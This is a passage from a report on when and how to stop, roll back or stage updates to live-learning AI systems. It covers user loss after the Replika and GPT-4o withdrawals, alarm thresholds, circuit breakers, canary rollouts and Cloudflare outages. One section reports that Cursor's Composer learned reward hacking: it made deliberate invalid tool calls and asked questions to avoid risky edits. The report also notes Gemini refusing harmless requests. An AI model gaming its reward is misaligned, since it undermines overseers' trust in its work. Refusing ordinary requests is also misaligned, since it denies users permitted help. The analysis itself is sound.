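The mildest steps do little harm if the alarm is false. A company that freezes a healthy system for an hour loses an hour of learning. A longer freeze does more harm, since Yu and colleagues found that a recommender can quickly become less accurate without updates. A mistaken rollback discards every improvement made since the earlier version. If a coding model gets a new version every five hours, going back two days discards about ten rounds of training.

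A suspension removes the whole service for all users, including businesses that have built their own products on it. McEachran (2026) warns in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that a shutdown could disrupt daily work around the world and that organisations need a plan for one. Anthropic's customers experienced a limited version of this in June 2026, when the company withdrew two models on the US government's orders.

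False alarms also make staff slower to respond to the next alarm. Some users lose something they care about, which is the hardest of these harms to measure.

### Users who lose a chatbot

Two companies have removed a chatbot, or part of one, that many people were attached to. Neither was responding to a false alarm, but a mistaken shut-off would cause users the same loss.

On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika, an American app that offers AI companions, to stop processing Italians' data. It cited reports that minors could access sexual content. The company responded by removing erotic role-play, a paid feature, for users everywhere, and companions that used to flirt back now answered "let's change the subject".

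*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared 12,793 posts in Replika communities on Reddit from the weeks before and after the feature was removed. Posts that mentioned mental-health problems rose from 4 (0.13%) to 63 (0.65%), and posts that mentioned refunds rose from 3 to 321. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141. Negativity did not rise in the same weeks of 2022, or after another Replika update in June 2023, so the removal is the likely cause. But people who post in such communities are probably more attached to Replika than most users, and a post about distress does not establish that its writer has a mental illness.

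Seven weeks after the change, the company let anyone who had joined before February return to the old version. De Freitas and colleagues tested whether an offer like this helps. They asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update and to rate how much they would mourn their original companion, on a 100-point scale:

| Imagined update | No way back | Option to go back |
|---|---|---|
| The companion turns cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |
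| The companion stays the same | 8.5 | 16.2 |

The option to go back reduced the mourning but left most of it. It also slightly increased mourning among people whose companion had not changed, perhaps because the offer made them suspect a change. A company that reverses a mistaken shut-off should therefore expect some of the damage to remain. But the participants were only imagining an update, and people may misjudge how they would feel.

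OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o affected people who used it for work as well as for companionship. On August 7, 2025, the company made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. It brought GPT-4o back within days, after protests. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the protest's hashtag. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, and about 13% described depending on it for work. One user with a creative business called its removal without notice "a huge blow to business".

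The way OpenAI made the change also mattered. Among posts that described it as forced or imposed, about half demanded rights or a say in the decision, compared with 15% of the rest. Only 31 posts described it that way, so the difference is uncertain. All the posts came from 381 accounts, too few to show how ChatGPT's users overall felt. Commenters' reactions also varied. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compared comments in Japanese and English, quotes one person who cried all morning and others who complained mainly about GPT-5's uneven performance.

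In September 2025, after restoring GPT-4o, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT might switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. This was a partial shut-off, aimed at the conversations where attachment was likely to be strongest. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts from the campaign to keep the model, up to the end of March 2026. Users wrote about their relationship with the model and also questioned whether its replacements could do the same job.

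Their complaint that the newer models were cold may not be accurate. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of several generations of GPT models, concluded that the models' empathy had not changed. It suggests reading the protest as grief over a lost attachment. Grief is a real harm even when the replacement is just as good, so a company can't dismiss it by pointing to test scores.

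But a company that simply added up users' distress at a shut-off would be slowest to stop the systems that had made people most dependent. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. A live-learning system trained on approval could strengthen users' attachment with every update, so shutting it off would cause more distress the longer it had been learning.

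### Where to put the threshold

The short formula below compares the cost of a false alarm with the cost of waiting. It is illustrative, and its prices are invented.

Let F be the cost of one false shut-off, h the harm a real fault does per hour, r the number of real faults per hour, and n the number of answers the company checks per hour. A is again the average run length, which is the average number of answers between false alarms, and D measures how strongly each answer indicates the fault.

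A company that checks n answers an hour has n/A false alarms an hour, which cost F·n/A. A real fault continues for about ln(A)/D answers before the alarm sounds, the delay that Xie and colleagues give for the best rules. That is ln(A)/(D·n) hours, so real faults cost r·h·ln(A)/(D·n) per hour on average. Adding the two gives

hourly cost = F·n/A + r·h·ln(A)/(D·n).

A higher threshold raises A, which makes false alarms rarer but lets real faults run longer. The total is lowest where the gain from raising A a little more exactly equals the loss. Setting the derivative with respect to A to zero gives

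−F·n/A² + r·h/(D·n·A) = 0, and so A = F·D·n²/(r·h).

Suppose a company checks 1,000 answers an hour and wants to catch a doubling of the harmful share from 0.1% to 0.2%, for which D is 0.000387. A false shut-off costs $500,000, and each of the four real faults a year does $100,000 of harm an hour. The best A is then about 4.2 million answers, or one false alarm about every 176 days. At that setting, a real fault will run for about 39 hours before the alarm.

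If each fault did ten times as much harm, the company should set a lower threshold and accept a false alarm every 18 days, but the delay would fall only to about 33.5 hours. Because the delay grows with the logarithm of A, each division of A by ten shortens it by the same six hours and makes false alarms ten times as frequent.

The table shows what other changes would do if the company adjusted its threshold to suit each one:

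| Situation | Time between false alarms | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 176 days | 39 hours |
| Ten times the harm per hour | 18 days | 33.5 hours |
| A false shut-off costs $5,000 | 1.8 days | 27.5 hours |
| Each answer gives twice the evidence (D doubles) | 353 days | 20.6 hours |
| The company checks 2,000 answers an hour | 353 days | 21.5 hours |

Doubling the evidence from each answer (D) nearly halves the delay, to 20.6 hours, and halves the number of false alarms. To get the same delay by only lowering the threshold, the company would have to accept a false alarm about every three hours. Better measurement is therefore worth much more than a lower threshold. In the starting case, false alarms cost about $1 million a year and undetected faults about $15.8 million. Doubling D would save about $8 million of that total, so the company could reasonably spend several million dollars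 a year on a more accurate way of judging answers.

It could also judge more of the answers. The chatbot in the previous section gave a million answers a day, about 42,000 an hour. If software could check them all without mistakes, the best threshold would give a delay of about an hour and a half and one false alarm every 20 years.

A stop that causes little disruption justifies a much lower threshold than one that causes a lot. A company could disable one feature at the first moderate sign of trouble and suspend the whole system only on stronger evidence, provided that the fault operates through that feature.

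The formula treats F and h as costs to one party, but the company bears much of F and users bear most of h. If the company counted only a tenth of the harm to users, it would choose a threshold that gives a false alarm about every five years, and the delay would grow from 39 hours to 45. A more serious effect is that the company would spend too little on measurement, because doubling D would appear to save only about $900,000 a year when the true saving is around $8 million.

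The model assumes that each hour of a fault does as much harm as the last, but a fault that a live-learning system reinforces can get worse by the hour, which favours stopping sooner. The model also leaves out any delay between the alarm and the shut-off.

### Alarms that staff stop believing

People often check an alarm before they act on it, and they check more carefully if most alarms have been false. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, measured how often false alarms could occur with five common drift detectors, programs that compare new data with a reference set and report a change. Singh simulated 30 days of monitoring with a public dataset about adults' incomes. Each day's batch was a random sample from the same data as the reference, so any alarm was false.

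One detector, the population stability index (PSI), is widely used in industry. It divides the reference data into ten equal groups and checks whether the new data fall into those groups in the same proportions. The number of false alarms depended heavily on the size of the daily batch:

| Records per day | Days with a false PSI alarm, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 30 |
| 100 | 29 |
| 150 | 12.2 |
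| 200 | 1.6 |
| 250 | 0.4 |
| 300 or more | 0 |

A small sample fills the ten groups unevenly by chance, which produces an average PSI of about 9 divided by the number of records. For 300 records that is 0.03, but for 50 it is 0.18, just under the usual alarm level of 0.2, so an ordinary day can easily set off the alarm. An engineer who applied that level to a small product or a small group of users would get frequent alarms caused by chance alone.

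The other four detectors gave false alarms on no more than three days in 30 at any batch size. But a low count can also mean a detector is insensitive. Singh gradually raised the ages in the data and ran the detectors again. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the whole spread of values, took about two days to detect a shift of 20 years and about a week to detect one of 5 years. Another detector, maximum mean discrepancy, had almost no false alarms but detected none of the shifts.

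Running many tests at once makes a false alarm more likely. Suppose software tests 14 independent columns of data every day, allows each test a 5% chance of a false positive, and raises an alarm if any test fails. It would give a false alarm on about 51% of days. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, which reduces false alarms to about 5% of days but makes each test less sensitive.

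Singh credits this correction in the summary with a substantial reduction in false alarms, but the detailed results list the same number with and without it at every batch size. Although the arithmetic behind the correction is sound, this experiment does not show how much it helps in practice.

Singh warns that frequent false alarms lead engineers to ignore or switch off their monitoring. The losses at Knight and Citigroup, where staff left automatic warnings unread, suggest how costly ignoring warnings can be.

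This further weakens the case for a low threshold. In the cost model's starting case, the company has about two false alarms and four real faults a year, so one alarm in three is false. When the harm is ten times as large and the threshold is lower, it has about 21 false alarms for the same four faults, so five alarms in six are false. Staff who know this would have good reason to look for a second sign before shutting anything down. The lower threshold detected the fault six hours sooner, but six extra hours of checking would cancel that gain.

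### Thresholds that backfire

People who see a threshold approaching may change their behaviour in ways that trigger it. The best evidence comes from stock markets, many of which have circuit breakers that halt all trading when prices move too far. These halts also stop people who have good reasons to trade.

China introduced a stock market circuit breaker at the start of 2016. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move ended trading for the day. The index hit both limits on Monday, January 4, the first trading day of the year, and again that Thursday. The second time, it hit the 7% limit about a minute after trading resumed, and the market closed for the day less than half an hour after opening.

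The authorities suspended the mechanism that evening. A spokesman for the regulator denied that the mechanism was the main reason for the slump but said its "negative effect" had "outweighed its positive effect", according to Reuters' *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016). Analysts told Reuters that the two limits were too low and too close together. BOFIT (2016), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, reported that the regulator thought the mechanism had amplified volatility.

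The United States had made a similar mistake in 1997. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a review by US exchanges and trading firms, gives the history. The first American limits, set in 1988, were falls of 250 and 400 points in the Dow Jones index, or about 12% and 19% at the time. Those percentages shrank as the index rose. The exchanges raised the limits to 350 and 550 points in early 1997, but by October 27 a 350-point fall was only 4.5%, and the market had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945.

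The first limit halted trading for half an hour that afternoon. Prices fell another 200 points within 24 minutes of reopening, and the second limit closed the market for the day. Regulators' staff later concluded that the limits had been far too low. The limits were fixed and had gone out of date because the normal level had moved, which can also happen in a system that learns from its users.

Today, US stock trading halts for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7%, and again if it falls 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, the 7% limit halted the market four times in ten days. On March 16, the index reached that limit after one second of trading. Software halted more than 9,000 securities promptly each time. At the futures exchange CME, staff had to wait to hear of the halt on a conference call and then act by hand. This took about a minute, and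 traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts during those delays.

Economists disagree about whether circuit breakers make such falls worse. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) describes a "magnet effect", in which prices are drawn towards the limit. Investors can't sell during a halt, so some sell early as the limit approaches, which pushes the price down and makes the halt more likely. The researchers built a mathematical model of this behaviour and compared it with trading in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. Volatility rose increasingly fast as the market neared the limit.

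*The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (Wong, Kong and Li, 2020) used detailed share-price records and found the magnet effect in China's January 2016 halts too. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that those halts made prices slower to reach the right level and increased speculation.

The evidence from March 2020 mostly counts against a magnet effect. The MWCB Working Group notes that on March 11 the index fell 6.07% but stopped short of the 7% limit. On each of the four days with a halt, prices fell further after trading resumed but never reached the next limit, at 13%. The group takes this to mean that neither limit was pulling prices down. *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, a summary of research by the World Federation of Exchanges, reports that traders avoided aggressive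 trading just before the halts, whereas a magnet effect would have made them rush to trade. Both reviews come from the industry that runs the halts, and four days is a small sample.

Another analysis of March 2020, *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, found that prices became more volatile immediately after trading resumed, but that people bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest. On balance, the halts seemed to help.

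The two sets of findings are compatible if the effect depends on how far the limit lies from ordinary price movements. The US market has had a 7% fall on only 16 days since 1962, four of them in March 2020. China's market is more volatile, so a merely bad day could trigger a 5% limit. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, use a model to show how a limit like China's can go wrong. Selling early to get ahead of a crash is normally risky, because the crash may never come and the seller will have sold too cheaply. A tight limit caps that loss by stopping the price from falling much further, which encourages more people to sell early. When a crash is fairly likely, however, their model favours a tight limit.

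In an interview for Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Chen advised regulators to set wider limits in more volatile markets. Chen also urged them to look for direct signs that a market has stopped working rather than rely on prices alone, because a steep fall may be a correct response to bad news. Chen saw no obvious signs of such a failure in March 2020 and thought the market "probably would have been fine without the trading halts". By that standard, all four halts were false alarms. The Working Group points out that volatility subsided after trading resumed, but we can't know whether it would have subsided without the halts.

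A limit on a live-learning system could backfire in the same way if users know about it and gain by acting first. Suppose a shop's assistant stops granting refunds once it has paid out $50,000 in an hour, and customers find out. Customers with doubtful claims would rush to file them early in the hour, and the assistant would reach its limit even when it was working properly.

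## How much does a staged rollout catch?

A staged rollout first gives a new version to a small group of users, called the canary, and widens the group if the measurements look good. It catches faults that quickly change something the company measures. Waze, a navigation app, estimated that canaries could prevent a quarter of all its incidents, including most of those that users would notice, according to Google Cloud's *Canary analysis*. A canary also limits the damage while people decide what to do about a fault. It works less well against faults that build up slowly, and a system that gets a new version every few hours leaves little time for one.

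### From offline tests to full release

A new version normally goes through offline tests before any user sees it. Real traffic is more varied than any test, so some defects get through, and engineers look for these on the canary. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a new version that fails 20% of the requests it handles. If it receives only 5% of traffic as a canary, 1% of all requests fail instead of 20%.

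The canary protects users here but also makes the fault harder to see, because an overall error rate of 1% could have many causes. Google advises engineers to measure the canary separately and compare it with the control, the users who still have the old version. In the example, the error rate is then about 20% in the canary and very low in the control. If the gap is too wide, software can automatically halt the rollout and restore the old version, or call an engineer. Otherwise, the rollout continues.

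Measuring both groups at the same time also helps with the moving baseline that complicates alarms on live-learning systems. If users begin to ask harder medical questions, the share of harmful answers rises in both groups, and the difference between them still reflects the new version. Comparing this week with last week would not separate the effect of the new version from that of the harder questions. Google warns that an engineer who releases on a Monday and compares results before and after may be measuring the difference between a weekend and a working day.

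The new version being tested (the canary) and the old version (the control) are never completely separate. The canary's reply can change what a user asks next, and the control may receive that request. Learning could make this interference much larger. If both versions train on the same pool of feedback or search the same memory, users' reactions to the canary also change the control, and the difference between the two shrinks. To compare them accurately, a company has to keep the canary's data separate from the control's until the test is over.

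The problems a canary can catch depend on what it measures. Google suggests ranking measurements by how clearly they reveal problems that users would notice, then using perhaps the top dozen at most. Noisy measurements such as processor use can make good versions fail so often that engineers ignore the canary or switch it off. A misleading measurement can let a bad version pass, as users' ratings did in GPT-4o's A/B test.

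Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, uses several stages, which Microsoft's *Advancing safe deployment practices* describes:

1. Teams run artificial workloads and stress tests in a shared test environment.
2. The change goes to "canary regions", complete Azure regions that host some of Microsoft's own services and a small set of invited customers.
3. A pilot phase tries it on more varied hardware, still at a small scale.
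4. It spreads to the other regions in turn. Azure regions come in pairs, and one region of each pair gets the change before the other.

Between stages, the change waits for a set "bake time" while software monitors for problems. Microsoft's *Recommendations for safe deployment practices* advises measuring this time in hours and days, not minutes. Office workers log on in the morning and gamers in the evening, so a one-hour test would miss one group or the other. Central policies set the pace, so a developer cannot speed up a change even if they are sure it is harmless. Microsoft makes rare exceptions, such as for an urgent security fix.

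Microsoft has since found some of its own stages too short. Azure Front Door, which delivers web content from sites around the world, had two outages in October 2025. Microsoft reported that faulty data affected about 26% of those sites in the first outage. Its repairs included extra stages and longer bake times. Servers now also have to process a new configuration before the rollout moves on, so that Microsoft can stop an incompatible configuration at the canary stage.

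### A canary for the million-answer chatbot

Suppose a new version of the chatbot that gives a million answers a day doubles the share of harmful answers from 0.1% to 0.2%. The company puts it on a 1% canary, which gives 10,000 answers a day, and still accepts one false alarm a year. The canary gives 3.65 million answers a year instead of 365 million, so the alarm threshold, ln A, falls from 19.7 to 15.1. Dividing that threshold by D, which is still 0.000387, gives about 39,000 answers until the alarm.

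| | 1% canary | Full release |
|---|---|---|
| Answers until the alarm | 39,000 | 51,000 |
| Time until the alarm | 3.9 days | 73 minutes |
| Extra harmful answers by then | about 39 | about 51 |
| Extra harmful answers if people then take 12 hours to act | about 5 | about 500 |

The canary and the full release do nearly the same harm before the alarm, because it takes a similar number of harmful answers to trigger it. The canary takes longer to reach that number. The canary does less harm afterwards, while staff check the alarm, find the person in charge and agree on what to do. During those 12 hours, the full release gives 100 times as many extra harmful answers as the canary. If software rolled the version back within a minute of the alarm, the canary would prevent only about a dozen harmful answers.

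A canary also helps when the evidence takes a fixed time to arrive, regardless of traffic. If bad financial advice came to light only after 30 days, a full release would have produced 30,000 extra harmful answers by then, and a 1% canary would have produced 300. But the company would have to keep the version in the canary stage for the whole month.

Larger faults show up sooner. If 1% of the new version's answers were harmful, a tenfold rise, the canary would detect the fault in about two and a half hours. A canary that lasted one day would typically catch only faults that at least tripled the harmful share. Widening the canary to 10% of users would cut the time needed to detect a doubling from 3.9 days to 11 hours, but 12 hours of human delay would then add about 50 harmful answers instead of 5. This is a reason to start with a small group, which can expose the worst faults within hours,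 and to look for milder ones as the group grows.

### Versions that last five hours

Cursor's coding model, Composer, shows how hard it is to fit such waiting times into live learning. In each round, Cursor trains the model on billions of tokens from users' sessions, runs the new version through a set of tests, including CursorBench, and deploys it if the results show no significant decline. The whole process takes about five hours. Jackson and colleagues mention no canary between the tests and the release.

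In a reported A/B test of the method on an earlier model, Composer 1.5, users kept the model's edits in their code 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the model responded 10.3% faster. These gains are modest, but they could add up if training repeats several times a day.

During training, Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores without doing better work, a problem known as reward hacking. The first involved tool calls, the commands a model issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Suppose a successful attempt scores 1 and a failed one −1. On a task that the model gets right 20% of the time, an honest attempt averages 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, while an invalid call carries no penalty. Composer learned to issue invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this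 by counting them as failures. Jackson and colleagues don't say how they discovered this.

Cursor caught the second hack, which was subtler, through monitoring. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and Composer could not lose points for code it hadn't written. It began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Some of those questions were useful, since a model should ask when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward led it back to editing. The share of responses that contained edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not changed the reward. After the change, the share stabilised.

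An A/B test that measured only the share of edits users keep could have made this second hack look like progress. Suppose the model gets 100 tasks, 80 easy and 20 risky. Users keep 90% of the easy edits and 40% of the risky ones, or 80 of 100 in total. If the model asks a question instead of editing on every risky task, users keep 72 of 80 edits. The share kept rises from 80% to 90%, even though the model has finished less work. The test therefore has to report the number of edits as well as the share kept.

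Jackson and colleagues argue that hacks are harder to get away with in live training than in simulation, because real users who need working code complain when they don't get it. Each hack then serves as a bug report. This argument is plausible for broken code, but it depends, as they acknowledge, on whether the reward captures what users want. It is less reassuring about faults that users like.

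During a canary of several days, Cursor could train more than a dozen further versions, each built on the one under test. A canary short enough to fit within the five hours between versions would collect little data. At the million-answer chatbot's traffic, a 1% canary would collect about 2,100 answers in that time, enough to detect only a fault that made harmful answers about seven times as common. Detecting a doubling before the next version arrived would require a canary of about 23% of all users, and even then the alarm would come, on average, just as the version was due for replacement.

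A company can release updates often and still stage each rollout. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, updated one of its systems more than 50 times in a week, or about once every three hours, according to *Code Orange* (2026). Each update moved through groups of customers, starting with those on the free plan, and successive updates often overlapped. This works because the faults Cloudflare most fears, such as a server returning errors, show up almost at once. Google, however, advises against running several canaries (trial releases to a small share of users) at a time, because they can contaminate each other's results and are hard to track in an emergency.

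A staged rollout is also harder for Composer because its users supply the training data. Training works best on reactions to the current version, and it needs large batches because the reactions are noisy. If a batch took two hours to collect from all users, a 1% canary would need more than eight days to collect one. So the company can't keep a new version from most users without also leaving the next round of training short of data. Longer tasks will make this worse. Users now react within an hour of an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for hours before anyone looks at the result. Google's rule for slow jobs is that a canary should last at least as long as one job.

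A company could instead test a series of versions together by leaving a small group of users on an old version for two weeks and comparing them with everyone else. This would catch small changes that add up, as ESMA warns they can in trading algorithms. If every five-hourly update raised the harmful share by 1% of its previous level, the share would double in about 15 days. The test would not stop a bad version on its first day, and users in the comparison group would go two weeks without improvements.

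### When waiting costs more than it saves

Every canary delays good versions as well as bad ones. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) measured this drawback in simulations with 13 streams of data. Eight were real data on subjects such as electricity, weather, flights and insects, and the other five were real data with added faults or sudden changes. A model predicted each item and received the right answer 800 items later.

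The RAR method retrains the model only if a detector signals a change, enough labeled data has arrived, and accuracy has clearly fallen. Otherwise it alerts a person. A retrained model first handles 20% of the traffic and then all of it. The old model stays ready, and RAR switches back to it if the new one does worse by more than a set margin. The researchers compared RAR with six simpler policies, including doing nothing, retraining on a schedule and retraining at every detector signal. Each policy earned a point for each correct prediction and lost points for each retraining, alert and rollback.

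No policy won on every stream, although they had predicted that RAR would. When the score penalized one retraining only as much as one wrong prediction, which is a very small penalty, either scheduled retraining or retraining at every signal had the best average score on each stream. With that penalty, removing the canary from RAR raised its score on 11 of the 13 streams, lowered it on one, and made no difference on the last, where nothing drifted and RAR never retrained. Removing the canary also removed rollback, because RAR can roll back only during a canary, so the result is evidence against the two together.

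Delay explains part of it, because the two canary stages held back each update for about 3,700 predictions, 1,600 of which were spent waiting for correct answers. The canary ended about 6,400 predictions after a change began. On the electricity data, the detector signalled a new change about every 1,700 predictions, so a model could be out of date before it had passed its test. On the weather data, RAR spent nearly half the stream testing new models and eventually approved two that were no more accurate than the old one.

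The canary also rejected good models. When Sadeghian and colleagues added it to the policy that retrained at every signal, it rejected as many as 57 new models in a single run on the forest data, including many that would have done better than the old one. A model can do badly on its first few hundred predictions even if it would do well on the next ten thousand. Measuring performance on those first few hundred more precisely did not reliably help, because they could be unrepresentative.

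Rollback did not prove worthwhile even when the data was corrupted. The researchers altered some of the flight data slightly enough to escape RAR's input checks, expecting the canary to catch models trained on it. In 22 of 30 runs, RAR rolled back after the corruption began. It still scored about 26,000 points less than retraining at every signal, over some 540,000 predictions, partly because its rules left each new model with less data to learn from.

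RAR did better when retraining carried a heavy penalty. When one retraining counted as much as several hundred wrong predictions, RAR beat all three alternatives on four streams: never retraining, retraining on a schedule, and retraining at every signal.

These results do not carry over directly to a chatbot, because the score treats all mistakes alike, and a rough formula shows why that matters. Let T be the length of the canary in hours and H the hours that people take to remove a bad version after the alarm. If a share b of new versions is bad, a canary is worthwhile when

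b·h·H > (1 − b)·g·T,

where h is the harm a bad version does per hour at full traffic and g is the benefit of a good one. Suppose people take 12 hours and the canary lasts four days. If one version in five is bad, a bad version must do at least 32 times as much harm per hour as a good one does good. If only one in 50 is bad, the figure is 392.

Few of the study's streams could meet this condition, because a retrained model was often much better than an outdated one, and a bad one only got more predictions wrong. The case for a canary is stronger with a chatbot, because a routine update may improve its answers only slightly, while a rare bad one could encourage thousands of people to make dangerous decisions. The formula also favours shorter canaries, and automatic rollback weakens the case for any canary, except against faults that are discovered late.

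### Updates that bypass the stages

Some of the most frequent updates never go through a staged rollout. Until late 2025, Cloudflare released new software to its own employees first, then to free customers and then to the rest, and could undo a release automatically. But it sent configuration changes, which alter the settings of software already running, to its whole network within seconds. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) attributes two large outages to this difference.

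The first involved a Cloudflare machine-learning model that judges whether a website visitor is a person or a bot. Cloudflare's bot-detection models learn from the traffic on its network, and the company updates them constantly because attackers keep changing their methods. Every five minutes, Cloudflare generated a new file listing the model's features and sent it straight to every server. On November 18, 2025, a change to a database's permissions filled the file with duplicate entries. The file normally listed about 60 features, and the software that read it could hold no more than 200. The new file exceeded that limit and the software crashed, as Cloudflare (2025) explained that day.

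Errors began at 11:28 UTC, and an automatic test detected them three minutes later. Finding the cause took far longer. Cloudflare was introducing the database change gradually, so the file was good or bad depending on which part of the database had produced it, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Staff suspected an attack, and their suspicion grew when the company's status page, which another firm hosted, went down at the same time. They stopped the bad files at 14:24, nearly three hours after the first alarm. By 14:30 they had sent an earlier, correct file to the whole network, and most traffic was flowing again.

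Learning did not cause the fault, but the fault spread by the same route as learned updates, so a bad model would have reached every server just as fast. Sites on an older version of Cloudflare's software stayed up, but the software gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so sites that blocked bots would have turned away many real people. An alarm that counted only server errors would have missed this.

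A kill switch triggered the second outage, on December 5. Cloudflare was gradually rolling out a change to protect customers against a newly disclosed security hole. An internal testing tool could not handle the change, so staff turned the tool off with a kill switch designed to disable faulty rules quickly, which reached all servers within seconds. They had used the switch before and followed the written procedure, but had never used it on a rule of this type. The software skipped the rule as instructed, but a years-old bug then made it look for the rule's result, and it failed when it found none.

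Cloudflare (2025) reports that websites accounting for about 28% of its web traffic returned errors for 25 minutes. Automatic alerts led staff to declare an incident after three minutes. They reversed the change 21 minutes later, and the reversal took about a minute to reach every server.

A kill switch has to work everywhere at once, so it can't go through a canary release that takes several days. But a company can test the switch beforehand on a small share of servers and on every kind of component it might have to stop. In December, Cloudflare could have turned off the testing tool gradually, because the tool posed no danger to customers. Cloudflare concluded in its review that near-instant changes are useful in many cases but rarely necessary.

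By spring 2026, Cloudflare had built a system that rolls out most internal configuration changes in stages and reverses them automatically if it detects trouble. If a server receives a file it cannot read, it keeps using the last good one. Cloudflare says the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic. The company also found that its security controls had kept staff from the tools they needed during the outages, so it set up backup access to 18 important services and practised using it with more than 200 employees.

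Safer rollouts bring their own risks. Cloudflare (2026) reported another outage in February 2026, after engineers tried to automate a risky manual task as part of the same programme. Pausing updates can also cause problems later. In an incident that ended on October 1, 2026, Microsoft had temporarily stopped system updates to a group of network gateways, according to its *Azure status history*. When the restriction expired, many updates that should have arrived gradually resumed within a short period, and the gateways' restarts flooded a shared control system with requests. A company that ends a freeze on a live-learning system should send the backlog through the canary first, because a week of held-back learning may be a much larger change than any update its users normally receive.

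## Should bad publicity or measured harm trigger the stop?

Both should, but they should trigger different steps. Complaints and press coverage are good reasons to investigate a system and to take a small, reversible step such as a freeze. Measured harm is the better reason to suspend it.

A reputational trigger is a complaint, news story or embarrassment that prompts a company to act. A harm-based trigger is a rule tied to measured or estimated harm, such as money lost, people hurt or the share of a chatbot's answers that are dangerous. Companies stopped Tay, GPT-4o's sycophantic update and Grok after offensive posts or user complaints, whereas the limits on trading systems are harm-based.

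### Galactica and Gemini

Publicity alone can prompt makers to withdraw a system quickly, as two cases show. Neither system was learning from its users, so the makers were not hurrying to stop a fault that grew with use.

Meta released a public demo of Galactica on November 15, 2022, according to Silicon UK's *Meta Galactica AI Model Suspended After Problems*. Galactica was a language model trained on 48 million scientific articles and meant to help scientists. It also produced a fake study about the benefits of eating crushed glass, Gizmodo reported. The team paused the demo two days after the release. In a statement printed in *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022), the team thanked people for their feedback and gave no measure of harm. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said the team was "distraught by the vitriol on Twitter".

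The pause ended the most visible use of Galactica, but not every use. Snoswell and Burgess (2022) pointed out in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* that researchers could still request the models and anyone could still get the code.

Google paused the Gemini chatbot's ability to generate images of people on February 22, 2024, three weeks after launching the feature. Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* that it had shown historical figures as members of the wrong race, and that critics including Elon Musk had called the company "woke". Raghavan (2024) explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless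 requests. Google's chief executive told staff that the results had "offended our users and shown bias", Michigan Public (2024) reported.

Google had been trying to avoid the opposite mistake of showing people of only one ethnicity. A test that measured only how varied the people were would have passed the faulty images, even though users could see for themselves that the images were wrong.

Neither company published evidence that anyone had been hurt, so we can't tell how much harm the two stops prevented. Little was lost by stopping, since one company ended a demo and the other a single feature.

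### Why organisations abandon algorithms

Publicity often speeds up a withdrawal, but many systems survive it. In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) built timelines of 40 campaigns against harmful algorithms, from chatbots to software that allocates home care. Organisations had abandoned 24 of the 40 algorithms by the time of the study, mostly by their own choice. Owners were more likely to respond promptly when criticism had spread widely. Oregon's human services department, for example, had spent four years trialling software that predicted child maltreatment. It decided to stop two weeks after a critical Associated Press story, which had prompted questions from a US senator. Campaigns that went through the courts took years.

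The researchers chose cases partly for how much public information existed about them, and press coverage is a large part of that information. Their sample therefore probably makes publicity look more important than it is. They also relied on public sources, which rarely reveal reasons such as cost or pressure from shareholders.

Governments give a somewhat different picture. Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, found 61 automated systems that public bodies had paused, cancelled or banned, and recorded every factor that seemed to have contributed. The commonest was doubt inside government about whether the system worked:

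| Factor | Systems, out of 61 |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society groups | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |

Of the 31 systems that governments cancelled after putting them into use, 17 had drawn critical press coverage and 18 ended after a government review or legal challenge. Almost every system that received a critical government review also had critical press coverage, so it is hard to say which mattered more.

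Companies also drop systems for reasons unrelated to harm. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, studied 91 abandoned systems from a database of AI incidents and surveyed practitioners about others. They concluded that the reasons varied and were often unrelated to ethics. Their list of possible reasons includes high costs, poor performance and a change of priorities.

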